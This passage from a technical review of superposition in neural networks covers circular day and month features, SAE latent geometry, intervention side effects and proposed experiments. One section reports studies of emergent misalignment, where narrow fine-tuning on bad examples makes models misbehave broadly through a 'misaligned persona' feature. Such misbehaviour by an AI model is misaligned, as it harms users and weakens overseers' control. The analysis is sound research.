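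To find candidate multi-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay on a circle, in order. The days and months also lay on circles in Mistral 7B. Such clear cases were rare. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility among 1,000 groups, and the researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

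The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so the causal evidence covers just the two larger models. The researchers moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carries enough information to identify the day.

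Llama-3.1-8B stores the month on a circle but doesn't add by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model works out "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they transplanted part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The model had combined the two inputs by layer 18, but a circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

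### One feature or seven?

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle. Only one day is active at a time, so the ReLU readout that Gurnee and colleagues worked out for points on a circle recovers all seven exactly. The plane therefore holds seven readable on/off features with overlapping directions, or 3.5 per dimension. But the same activations can equally be described as one two-dimensional feature, "day of the week", with no superposition.

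One way to choose is to test whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation towards Sunday, which suggests a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. But adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

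They also tried sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle along one day's direction, not into the gap between the two days. We would expect this from seven one-dimensional features, each with its own direction and strength. Under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, seven exact points on a circle are reducible, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs if the days are equally common. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are a discrete concept, so a continuous one such as colour may behave differently.

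### Circles from correlated features

Separate features can also form an ordered circle because of how often they occur together. In the Wikipedia text that Prieto and colleagues used for their word autoencoder, "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August". Even before any network compresses the word data, the months form a circle when plotted along the data's two main directions of variation.

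Prieto and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 12 synthetic features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. The circle therefore resulted from compression, which made overlap between correlated features useful.

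Prieto and colleagues propose using co-activation to tell whether a circle consists of separate on/off features in superposition or is a multi-dimensional feature. If neighbours on the circle are also the features that most often occur together, the circle probably consists of separate features, which they call *presence-coding*. If the shape appears even though the inputs are uncorrelated, the network has probably learned *value-coding* features, which are numbers it needs for a computation.

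To show that the second case occurs, the researchers trained one network on modular addition and another on questions such as whether one city lies north-west of another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so there were no correlations to exploit. The first network still learned circles and the second learned a map. When they kept only the value-coding directions, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% on addition and from 98% to 93% on the cities. When they removed only those directions, accuracy fell to 3% on addition and 22% on the cities. Such a circle needs no superposition, since it can consist of two perpendicular features, a cosine and a sine.

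The test is harder to apply to language. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from the assumption that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. Let $C(i-j)$ be the strength of the association between months $i$ and $j$, after correcting for how common each month is. Because $C$ is symmetric and repeats every twelve months, every whole number $n$ satisfies

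$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi n j}{12} = \lambda_n \cos\frac{2\pi n i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_n = \sum_r C(r)\cos\frac{2\pi n r}{12}$$

and the same holds for sines. Word embeddings represent the patterns with the largest $\lambda_n$ most strongly. If association falls off smoothly with distance, the largest is the slowest wave, $n = 1$, whose cosine and sine form a circle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument to other symmetries and use it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

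Karkada and colleagues then deleted every sentence that named two months. The circle survived at moderate embedding sizes, because many other words also vary with the time of year. A researcher who checked only whether months appeared together would have found no correlation and might have wrongly diagnosed value-coding. The test must therefore include correlations with the whole vocabulary. Prieto and colleagues leave its use on complex real-world models to future work.

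### Structure in the arrangement

The ordered circles also support a broader criticism, that the simplest version of superposition does not explain how features are arranged. Even if researchers had found and perfectly described every feature in a layer, and knew when each was active, this version would add only that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, with small overlaps for lack of space. A replacement layer could fit that account with the same features along random, nearly perpendicular directions. But the days of the week would no longer be in order, and later layers might be unable to use them. A complete table of the original directions would fix the replacement, but its millions of numbers would not help anyone understand the layer better.

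The same problem arises for features that don't form circles. SAE latents with related meanings tend to have similar directions, and when a wider dictionary splits a latent, the new latents usually stay close together. Having too few dimensions doesn't alone explain why the overlaps follow meaning.

Superposition might need an additional theory of how features are arranged in activation space, or a different theory might replace it. For example, a network could represent texts so that the distance between two activations reflects how much the texts differ in meaning. Recipes would then form one cluster and legal contracts another. An SAE trained on these activations would probably find a latent for each cluster, even if the network's computations used only the distances.

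This is a good objection to the idea that features are arranged arbitrarily. Correlations explain at least some of the arrangement, as the work on months shows, but the definition of superposition doesn't require the overlaps to be random. The possibility that a different theory is needed is more serious, because the definition doesn't apply if activations aren't sums of separate features at all.

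### Many latents on one curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied what SAEs do when a concept lies along a curve or surface. An SAE can represent the whole shape with a few latents that span its subspace, or cover it with many latents, each active on a small part. On synthetic mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, the outcome depended on how many latents the SAE could use at once.

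In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs did something in between, which Bhalla and colleagues call *dilution*. They represented each shape with many partly redundant latents, well over the number of dimensions it occupies. Among the latents for calendar years, some carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, describes a temperature curve with a latent for cold weather at one end and a latent for extreme heat at the other. Dilution would also help explain why SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents, since many different sets of latents can cover the same curve.

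Counting latents can overstate the number of features when many latents cover one shape, as in the earlier example of 20 latents on a single circle. If a layer had 100 such circles in perpendicular planes, each for a cyclic quantity such as the time of day or the season, an SAE would have 2,000 live latents in 200 dimensions. One latent might represent "around six in the evening" and have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each of its neighbours. But the layer would store only 100 angles, and no two of them would interfere.

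The packing degree doesn't solve this problem, because all 2,000 properties could count as readable features. Each one, such as whether it is around six in the evening, is an on/off property that a suitable readout can recover from the activation. Checking for linear redundancy would catch the case of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, but not this one, because the on/off values aren't linear combinations of the coordinates.

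A better count would first merge the latents that cover the same shape. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this approach failed to separate the groups on three known shapes, while statistics about which latents are active together worked well. Their preferred method can also group two latents that have a strong negative association, since latents for different parts of a curve are rarely active together. But latents for French and German text are also rarely active together, so the method could merge separate features and make the count too low.

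### Polytopes from random concepts

Geometric evidence can mislead about feature directions, as it can about neurons. Park and colleagues (2025) reported that language models represent categories as polytopes, such as triangles and tetrahedra, with a member of the category at each corner. They also found that the representations of concepts in a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "bird", are perpendicular in a specific way. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with random concepts and obtained the same polytopes. Random concepts and concepts with opposite meanings also passed the perpendicularity test for hierarchies.

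They trace both results to a step called *whitening*, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. In a high-dimensional space, this makes almost all of them nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular unit vectors are always $\sqrt2$ apart, so any three form an equilateral triangle and any four a regular tetrahedron.

Whitening also hides how much the original directions overlapped. Let the rows of $X$ be $n$ centred vectors in $m$ dimensions, scaled to an average squared length of 1. After whitening, $X^\top X = \frac{n}{m} I$, so the squared inner products, including those of each vector with itself, add up to

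$$\|XX^\top\|_F^2 = \|X^\top X\|_F^2 = m\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{m}$$

For unit-length vectors, this is the smallest total possible, whatever the network had learned.

The polytopes are therefore not evidence that models represent categories, though models may still do so. The circle of days, however, passes a similar check. Seven nearly perpendicular vectors would be about equally far apart, so no order would stand out. There are 360 possible loops through seven days, ignoring direction, but the shortest loop through the days' average activations followed the calendar in every case that Gupta and colleagues fitted.

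### Superposition of subspaces

Even if some features need several dimensions, they can still be in superposition with one another. Engels and colleagues restate the hypothesis in these terms:

$$h = \sum_i V_i\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is a list of $k_i$ numbers instead of a single value, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in a $k_i$-dimensional subspace of the layer. Bhalla and colleagues say that superposition arises when the total dimension of these subspaces, $\sum_i k_i$, exceeds $m$. The subspaces then can't all be perpendicular to one another. If every $k_i$ is 1, the condition reduces to the original one, that features outnumber dimensions.

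Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces can still grow exponentially with the layer's width. In their construction, the exponent shrinks with the square of the subspace dimension, so it is about a quarter as large for planes as for lines. The true reduction may be smaller, because their lower and upper bounds are far apart.

A usable restatement would first have to define when several dimensions belong to one feature. The statistical definition of irreducibility is one option. Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on interventions, in which a subspace qualifies if swapping its contents between any two prompts also swaps the relevant output. They didn't make it their main definition because it depends on which prompts are chosen.

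It would also have to specify the number of dimensions $k_i$ that each feature occupies. A circle seems to need two, but Karkada and colleagues' theory also predicts waves of smaller amplitude and higher frequency in further dimensions. For a loop of many evenly spaced items whose association decays exponentially with distance, their formula implies that the main circle accounts for at most $6/\pi^2$ of the variance, or about 61%. Therefore $k_i$ depends on how much of the remaining variance we ignore.

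Counting the dimensions of subspaces can also exaggerate how much a layer stores. Suppose a layer with three dimensions stores two angles, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each as a circle in its own plane:

$$h = (\cos\alpha,\; \sin\alpha + \cos\beta,\; \sin\beta)$$

The planes share the middle axis. The first and third numbers narrow each angle to two possibilities, and the middle number determines which are correct except in special cases. The two planes have four dimensions in total, more than the layer's three, so this is superposition by the criterion of Bhalla and colleagues. But the layer stores only two quantities. A restatement has to specify whether it counts the dimensions of the subspaces or the quantities that vary within them.

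Finally, the restatement needs a measure of accuracy for features with several dimensions. The squared error in $R^2$ can be replaced with the squared distance between the true and estimated $g_i$, but accuracy should be measured separately on the inputs where the feature is active, because $R^2$ over all inputs can be misleading. Suppose a rare temperature feature lies on a short arc at distance 1 from the origin, with a typical spread of 0.1. A readout that detects only whether the text mentions a temperature, and guesses the middle of the arc whenever it does, would have an $R^2$ of about 0.99 over all inputs, even though it cannot tell one temperature from another.

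Nobody has measured the total dimension of the readable subspaces in a language model. Engels and colleagues describe their evidence for the multi-dimensional hypothesis as preliminary, and Shi and colleagues note that the known curved and multi-dimensional cases don't show how common such features are. Counting subspaces will give nearly the same answer as counting directions if such features are rare, but dictionaries of single directions could greatly overstate the number of features if they are common.

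## Interventions on features that overlap

Most of the evidence so far concerns what a researcher can read from a layer. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations and observes what the network does next, which can show whether the network uses a direction. Interventions can also test for overlap, because changing one feature should disturb another by a predictable amount if their directions overlap and later layers rely on both.

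### The predicted side effect

Suppose a layer holds $h = \sum_k f_k w_k$, and later layers read feature $j$ by projecting onto a vector $v_j$, scaled so that $\langle v_j, w_j\rangle = 1$. Increasing feature $i$ by $\alpha$ adds $\alpha w_i$ to the activation, which changes the reading of feature $j$ to

$$\langle v_j,\, h + \alpha w_i\rangle = \langle v_j, h\rangle + \alpha\,\langle v_j, w_i\rangle$$

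The last term is the side effect, which equals $\alpha$ times the cosine between $w_i$ and $w_j$ if the directions have length 1 and later layers read each feature along its own direction. Adversarial attacks on classifiers exploit the same inner products.

Later layers don't have to read features this way. For example, the directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5. A layer that reads the first feature with $v_1 = (1, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3})$ still picks up nothing from the second, because $v_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$. Overlap therefore doesn't guarantee a side effect when the layer has enough dimensions.

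When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of linear readouts in the later layers can eliminate every side effect. The table of all products $\langle v_j, w_i\rangle$ still has ones on its diagonal and rank at most $m$, so the earlier lower bound of $d(d-m)/m$ on total squared overlap also applies to the side effects. For 2,000 features in 768 dimensions, a typical side effect is at least about 3% of the change in the steered feature, which is small enough to miss when testing a single pair.

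A threshold can completely hide an intervention's side effect on another feature. Suppose an intervention of strength $\alpha$ has a side effect of $0.3\alpha$ on an inactive feature, and the readout subtracts 0.3 before applying a ReLU. The inactive feature's reading then stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches 1, after which it rises by 0.3 per unit of $\alpha$. A test that stops at $\alpha = 0.5$ would miss the side effect, but it wouldn't show that the prediction of a side effect was wrong.

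None of this depends on the neuron axes, because rotating the layer along with the later weights leaves every product $\langle v_j, w_i\rangle$ unchanged. The effects of editing a single neuron do depend on the axes. In the rotated pair of perpendicular features, raising the first neuron by 1 raises feature $a$ by 0.71 and lowers feature $b$ by 0.71, whereas steering along the direction of $a$ does not change $b$. Editing a neuron can therefore have side effects even when the features are not in superposition.

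### Side effects without overlap

Projecting the steered activation onto $v_j$ in the same layer will always confirm the formula, because the result follows from arithmetic. To learn about the network, we have to measure the effect in later layers or at the output, where other mechanisms can also produce side effects.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering a language model along five directions, for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Steering for one trait also changed behaviour associated with others, even though the largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086. The study's explanation is that different changes to the activation lead to the same general shift in behaviour. Features can also affect one another through ordinary computation, as when a later layer uses "mentions a dog" to compute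 "mentions an animal".

Errors in the dictionary can also cause an intervention on one feature to change another. In the earlier example of absorption, the "dog" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the "animal" feature, although the "dog" and "animal" features are perpendicular. Steering along that latent therefore raises both features.

Even a side effect that grows in proportion to the cosine doesn't show that both directions are features. Let $u$ be *any* unit vector with cosine $c$ to a feature direction $w_j$, so that $u = c\,w_j + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,r$ for some perpendicular unit vector $r$. If $g$ is the gradient of an output with respect to the activation, a small step along $u$ changes that output by

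$$\alpha\,\langle g, u\rangle = \alpha c\,\langle g, w_j\rangle + \alpha\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\langle g, r\rangle$$

When the second term averages to zero, steering along $u$ has $c$ times the effect of steering along $w_j$, even if the network does not use $u$ as a separate feature. A study of overlapping latents therefore needs a control that steers along random vectors with the same cosines to the target.

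*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a way to control the model, but that showing the model represents the concept as an internal variable takes more evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of input and effects specific to that concept. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which a penalty that favors perpendicular features reduced interference between them under intervention. This experiment comes closer to testing the mechanism because it changes the overlap itself. If the penalty acts only on a dictionary, though, the improvement may come from removing badly estimated directions rather than from changing how the network stores its features.

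### Unrelated latents with similar directions

*Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions* (Gong, Lai and Song, 2025) is the most direct study of such side effects in language models. The researchers used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They used a language model to describe each latent, then looked for pairs with unrelated descriptions but high cosine similarity between their directions. They then steered along one latent and measured whether the model's ten most likely next tokens moved closer in meaning to the other latent's strongest token.

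Interventions on overlapping latents produced a shift that was larger for pairs with higher cosines and generally weaker in GPT-2 than in Pythia. Overlap between latents was also more common than expected by chance. In one layer of Pythia, about 14% of pairs had a cosine above 0.1, compared with about 1% for random directions in 512 dimensions.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. For each sentence, the researchers tried strengths from $-20$ to 20 and kept the one that worked best. This selection inflates the average for any direction and discards the sign of the effect, which the inner product also predicts. The random latents used as a baseline went through the same selection, so the comparison is still fair, but most of them have small cosines with the target. An arbitrary vector with a cosine of 0.4 might therefore have done as well as a real latent. When the researchers used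 gradients instead of SAE directions in Pythia, the effect varied much less with the cosine. They suggest this may be because gradients don't depend on the SAE's measure of interference and because SAE latents are partly arbitrary.

An early version of the study also illustrates how neuron measurements can differ from feature measurements. It counted only connections above 0.2 between neurons and groups of latents, and classified fewer than 5% of neurons as polysemantic. But a unit-length direction spread evenly over 500 neurons has no coordinate above 0.045, so two such directions could have a cosine of 0.5 without adding any connections to the count.

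### Shared overlaps in different models

Many of the overlapping pairs appeared in both small models. In *Signal in the Noise*, a summary of the later work, Gong, Lai and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models is "NOT random". They also used indirect interventions, which don't need an SAE, to test whether the shared pairs predict interference in larger models.

The results were mixed. For three topics (locations, numbers and science) in three larger models, interventions based on high-overlap latents beat random controls in all nine comparisons, by about 0.3 to 6 percentage points, and eight of the differences were significant. For several other topics, the transfer was unclear. In the two small models that supplied the pairs, the same kind of intervention did worse than random in two of six comparisons. If shared overlap caused the transfer, one would expect the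 most consistent results in those two models.

Correlated data could explain why different models have the same overlaps. In the word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, words that occur together get overlapping directions, and two models trained on similar text should learn similar correlations. Gong and colleagues looked for such relations by asking two language models about 459,229 shared pairs. At least one model identified a plausible association in only 27.7% of them. Neither identified one between Beethoven and frustration and suffering, a pair that the researchers suggest might reflect Beethoven's deafness.

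In a second test, a language model compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair matched for similarity of description, and chose the high-overlap pair as more related 64.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. So at least some of the apparently unrelated latents are related. The remaining pairs may reflect correlations that a language model can't recognise from two short descriptions. Counting how often the latents are active together would test this more directly. It would also help to know how many matches to expect by chance, since a dictionary of this size has over 500 million possible pairs.

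The study establishes that the learned directions overlap and that moving along them affects the output. It provides much weaker evidence that the network uses each direction as a separate feature. Showing that would require a matched random control. The study doesn't test whether features outnumber dimensions, because the design of the SAEs fixed the number of latents in advance.

### Fine-tuning that spreads

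Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to overlap between features. In their account, when training strengthens a feature that the narrow task needs, it also strengthens harmful features with nearby directions, in proportion to their inner products with it.

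To test this, they removed the training data closest to the harmful features. The number of misaligned outputs fell by about a third, from 87 to 57. They don't state the total number of samples, so these counts can't be converted into rates. If both counts come from equally large samples of independent outputs, the drop is at least 2.5 times its standard error, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. This calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs.

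The filtering result fits the overlap account, but examples close to harmful features may also contain more harmful content, in which case removing them should help even if no two features overlap. The harmful feature and the feature for the narrow task may also be close because they are related, as bad medical advice and general malice presumably are. That kind of overlap wouldn't imply a shortage of dimensions.

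A single feature that affects many behaviours would also explain the spread, without any overlap. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared SAE latents before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to a "misaligned persona". One latent for a toxic persona controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. The two explanations are compatible, because overlap could be the reason that narrow training activates the persona.

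*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that a model can also learn a narrow solution, with its own linear representation, if training penalizes changes to the model's output distribution. The general solution had a lower loss, was more robust to perturbations and had more influence on the pre-training text distribution.

A simplified calculation shows how far overlap alone could explain this. Suppose the task feature $w_i$ and a harmful feature $w_j$ have a cosine of 0.3, and later layers read each along its own direction. Changing the activation along $w_i$ strengthens both features. Changing it along $w_i - 0.3\,w_j$ strengthens only the task feature, but the vector must be about 5% longer to have the same effect on that feature. Ordinary training does not favour the second option, because nothing in the narrow data penalises the side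 effect. Overlap can therefore explain why misalignment spreads by default and why an added penalty can prevent it. But a 5% difference in length seems too small to be the main reason training favours the general solution, unless the overlaps are much larger than 0.3 or involve many harmful features at once.

### Editing names in GPT-2

A known circuit allows a more controlled test because researchers already have a good idea of which properties it uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this completion to attention heads that rely on the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

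The team first built a supervised dictionary. The direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this holds, minus the average over all sentences. To change Mary to Anna, they subtract one direction and add another:

$$h' = h - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anna}}$$

An edit counts as successful if the model makes the same prediction as it would with the activation from a real sentence about Anna. Tests with linear probes generally confirmed that the edits changed the intended property and did not change the others.

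SAE latents don't come with labels such as "Mary", so the team used an algorithm to choose which latents to remove and which to add. In the main comparison, the algorithm could change only two latents. The team also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an edit that replaced nearly all of it would succeed without separating the properties.

Among SAEs trained on activations from the same task, plain SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, as did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Plain SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than the plain SAEs trained on the task. An SAE with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values did significantly worse than those with trained decoders.

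This fits the causal editing test of Korznikov and colleagues, where a frozen decoder also did badly but a soft-frozen one did as well as a fully trained one. Makelov and colleagues didn't use a soft-frozen control, so their result shows that learned directions are better than random ones, but not how accurate the directions need to be.

The circuit test gives the best evidence in this section that a network uses the directions under study, since small edits change its answer in the intended way. It gives little evidence that the directions overlap, because perpendicular directions for names and positions would also allow such edits, and an SAE would still have to learn those directions.

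It doesn't establish the strong form either. The supervised dictionary has roughly 450 directions, judging by the team's estimate that about 100,000 latents could cover every combination of names and positions. The team edits whole groups of attention heads at once, and the group that copies the name to the output has eleven heads with 704 dimensions in total, enough for all 450 directions to be perpendicular. They couldn't all be perpendicular within a single head of GPT-2 small, whose output has only 64 dimensions. The names are also unusually easy to pack because they are mutually exclusive within each role, like the class labels of an image classifier.

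The latents may not match the properties one to one. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs spread the simple property of which name comes first over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small and mostly separate set of sentences with no obvious theme. Editing a latent can therefore be useful even if the latent is not a complete feature.

### A small component with most of the effect

The cosine between two whole directions may poorly predict the effect of an intervention. Shi and colleagues warn that a component with little variance can have a large effect on behaviour. In a 2026 experiment, a component with only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance accounted for most of the effect tested.

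Treat that figure as a share of squared length, and suppose two concept vectors of length 1 share exactly this component and are perpendicular in everything else. Their cosine is only about 0.065, but steering along either would have mostly the same effect. If they instead differ only in this component, where they are perpendicular, their cosine is about 0.935, yet their effects would be mostly different. A shared component of this kind could explain the side effects between the five nearly perpendicular steering vectors in the 35-billion-parameter model, although nobody has shown that it does.

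The experiment is evidence that the network uses part of the vector. It doesn't show that two features overlap, that features outnumber dimensions, or that the network ignores the other 93% of the vector, because that part may affect outputs the test didn't measure. Some of the remainder may also come from differences in the data that are correlated with the concept but aren't part of it. For example, a direction for "French" estimated by comparing French and English texts will also pick up differences in topic and punctuation.

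A better measure of overlap would give more weight to the directions that later layers respond to. One candidate is $w_i^\top A\, w_j$, where $A = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$ and $J$ contains derivatives with respect to this layer's activation. Sun and colleagues used a matrix of the same form for gradient superposition, but took derivatives with respect to the network's inputs.

For small changes, the overlap between two features can be measured by how similarly they move the outputs. Rotating the layer's coordinates doesn't affect this measure, which can be large for perpendicular directions and zero for directions that aren't perpendicular. Measuring overlap this way also changes how many dimensions are available to the features. If later layers respond to only 50 of a layer's 768 dimensions, 100 features that all affect the output must overlap within those 50, however they are stored in the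 rest, even though the full layer has enough dimensions to keep all 100 perpendicular.

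## Experiments that would separate the two levels

Most experimental results so far fit both superposition and polysemanticity without it, and few of the experiments were designed to distinguish the two. Without superposition, neurons can be polysemantic because the features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, or because features share a neuron by accident while other neurons go unused. Each of the five designs below includes a measurement that should differ between at least one of these cases and superposition, where a layer has more features than dimensions.

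### Rotate the activations

An experimenter can multiply the output $h$ of a layer's neurons by a random rotation $R$ and replace the next weight matrix $V$ with $VR^\top$. The network still computes the same function, because $(VR^\top)(Rh) = Vh$. The experimenter then recomputes the neuron-level scores, such as how many neurons two concepts share, and the angles between any known feature directions.

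The rotation preserves the angles between features whether or not they overlap, but it should change the neuron scores a great deal. In a layer with 512 neurons, a feature that was represented by its own neuron ends up spread over all of them, with a typical coordinate of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. Every neuron then responds a little to every feature. If a neuron score rises after the rotation, it depends on the choice of axes and can't serve as a measure of overlap between features.

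Shuffling the neurons is a useful control because, like rotation, it preserves all angles, but it should leave the distribution of neuron scores unchanged. One can also retrain an SAE on the rotated activations, which should produce a rotated copy of the old dictionary, apart from the differences that a new random seed would cause.

Researchers have already run parts of this design. Bolukbasi and colleagues found as many themes in random directions of BERT's space as in its coordinates, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found that Pythia's neurons detected compound words better than random combinations of neurons. Such comparisons can show that a layer's axes are special, but researchers can't tell whether the features overlap until they have reliable feature directions to measure.

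### Widen the network until every feature fits

A researcher could train the same kind of network at a series of widths, on data whose features the researcher has chosen, and continue past the width at which every feature could have its own dimension. For 2,000 features of unit length, that width is 2,000 dimensions, and the researcher would compare the average squared overlap between two feature directions at each width.

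| Width | Smallest possible average | Average for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.00145 | 0.00195 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00100 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.00050 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.00025 |

If features overlap only for lack of space, the overlap should vanish by width 2,000, whereas accidental sharing has no width at which it must stop. Suppose each feature settles at random on one of $m$ neurons. Two features then share a neuron with probability $1/m$, in which case their squared overlap is 1, so the average is $1/m$, the same as for random directions. The distribution is very different, though, because at width 2,000 about 1,000 pairs would overlap completely and nearly two million others not at all. If the features are perpendicular but rotated relative to the neuron axes, all the overlaps are zero and the neurons are still polysemantic.

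In the toy models of Prieto and colleagues and of Bal, forced overlap disappeared and features became perpendicular once the model's width matched the number of features. Training time is an essential control, because Bal's rarest features needed 8,000 steps instead of the usual 1,500.

The overlap score also needs checking, because Bal's formula omits a factor of the feature's squared length. Bal reports an unfamiliar regime in which 160 features share 20 dimensions and each seems to occupy only 0.08 of a dimension, low enough to count as possibly dropped in Bal's classification. The squared length averages 1.40 here, and the usual capacity formula, which includes it, gives about 0.11 per feature. That is close to an equal share of 0.125, so this looks like ordinary superposition with many features.

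Neuron counts can also mislead in wide layers. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), the share of neurons that respond to a single feature peaks when there is one neuron per feature. The share falls in wider layers, possibly because some neurons have nothing to represent. If 2,000 features each have their own neuron in a layer of 4,000, only half of the neurons are monosemantic, even though none are polysemantic.

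Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026, *Sparse Transformer*) provide a starting point for this design with real text. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their values for each token. This raises the neurons' automated interpretability score to 0.87, compared with 0.61 in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers.

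The imitator's neurons were polysemantic. Each original neuron was associated mainly with about 20 imitator neurons, and each of those with about 150 original neurons. Korznikov and colleagues call this asymmetry the expected signature of superposition, but it mostly follows from the sizes of the two layers. If 8,192 original neurons each map to 20 of the imitator's 1,024, the average imitator neuron has 160 partners. Imitators with 8,192 neurons or more would be a better test, since the features would no longer have to share neurons.

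The design can't settle the question for an ordinary language model, because nobody knows how many features it has. A wider model may also learn more features, in which case they could overlap at every width.

### Count the readable features in one layer

The most direct test of the strong form is to measure a packing degree. This means fixing the list of features, the layer, the readout, the tolerance and the test data in advance, then counting the features that the readout recovers. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any of the trained networks they reviewed. They list as an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or just a useful one.

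Suppose the list has 2,000 features and the layer has 512 dimensions. The lower bound on the average squared overlap is

$$\frac{2000-512}{512 \times 1999} \approx 0.00145$$

and random directions give $1/512$, or about 0.00195. These correspond to typical angles of 87.8 and 87.5 degrees. Finding that 2,000 estimated directions are nearly perpendicular therefore shows very little, since 2,000 meaningless labels could easily produce the same result.

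The average can be misleading even when the labels are meaningful. Suppose the layer has only 500 features, all perpendicular, and the list includes each one under four names. Each label then overlaps completely with three others, so the average squared overlap is $3/1999$, or 0.00150. That is closer to the minimum than the average for random directions, even though the layer has fewer features than dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead average each feature's largest overlap with any other feature. This measure would equal 1 for the list with duplicates and about 0.16 for random directions, so it can reveal duplicates but not meaningless labels.

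The missing evidence has to come from the readout scores. Suppose exactly ten of the 2,000 features are on at a time, each with strength 1, along random directions. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off, plus interference with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10/512}$, or about 0.14. A readout that outputs 1 when the projection exceeds 0.6 and 0 otherwise has an $R^2$ of about 0.997. All 2,000 features are readable, and the packing degree is 3.9.

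A linear readout would miss nearly all of the features. For uncorrelated features, the $R^2$ values of the best linear readout add up to at most 512, so at most 568 features can reach 0.9. Projection without a threshold gives an $R^2$ of about −2.9, which is worse than always guessing the average.

Now suppose 50 features are on at a time. The directions and their overlaps haven't changed, but no threshold raises the $R^2$ above about 0.55. At a tolerance of 0.1, the count for this readout falls from 2,000 to zero. A sparse solver might still recover the features, since $50\ln(2000/50)$ is about 184, well below 512.

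The count also depends on which inputs the readout has to handle. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that the required width grows like $k\log d$ if recovery only has to succeed with high probability for a given set of $k$ active features. Guaranteeing recovery for every possible set requires a width that grows roughly as $k^2$. Since $R^2$ is an average, it can be high even if the readout fails completely on unusual combinations of features.

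### How labels can fake a high count

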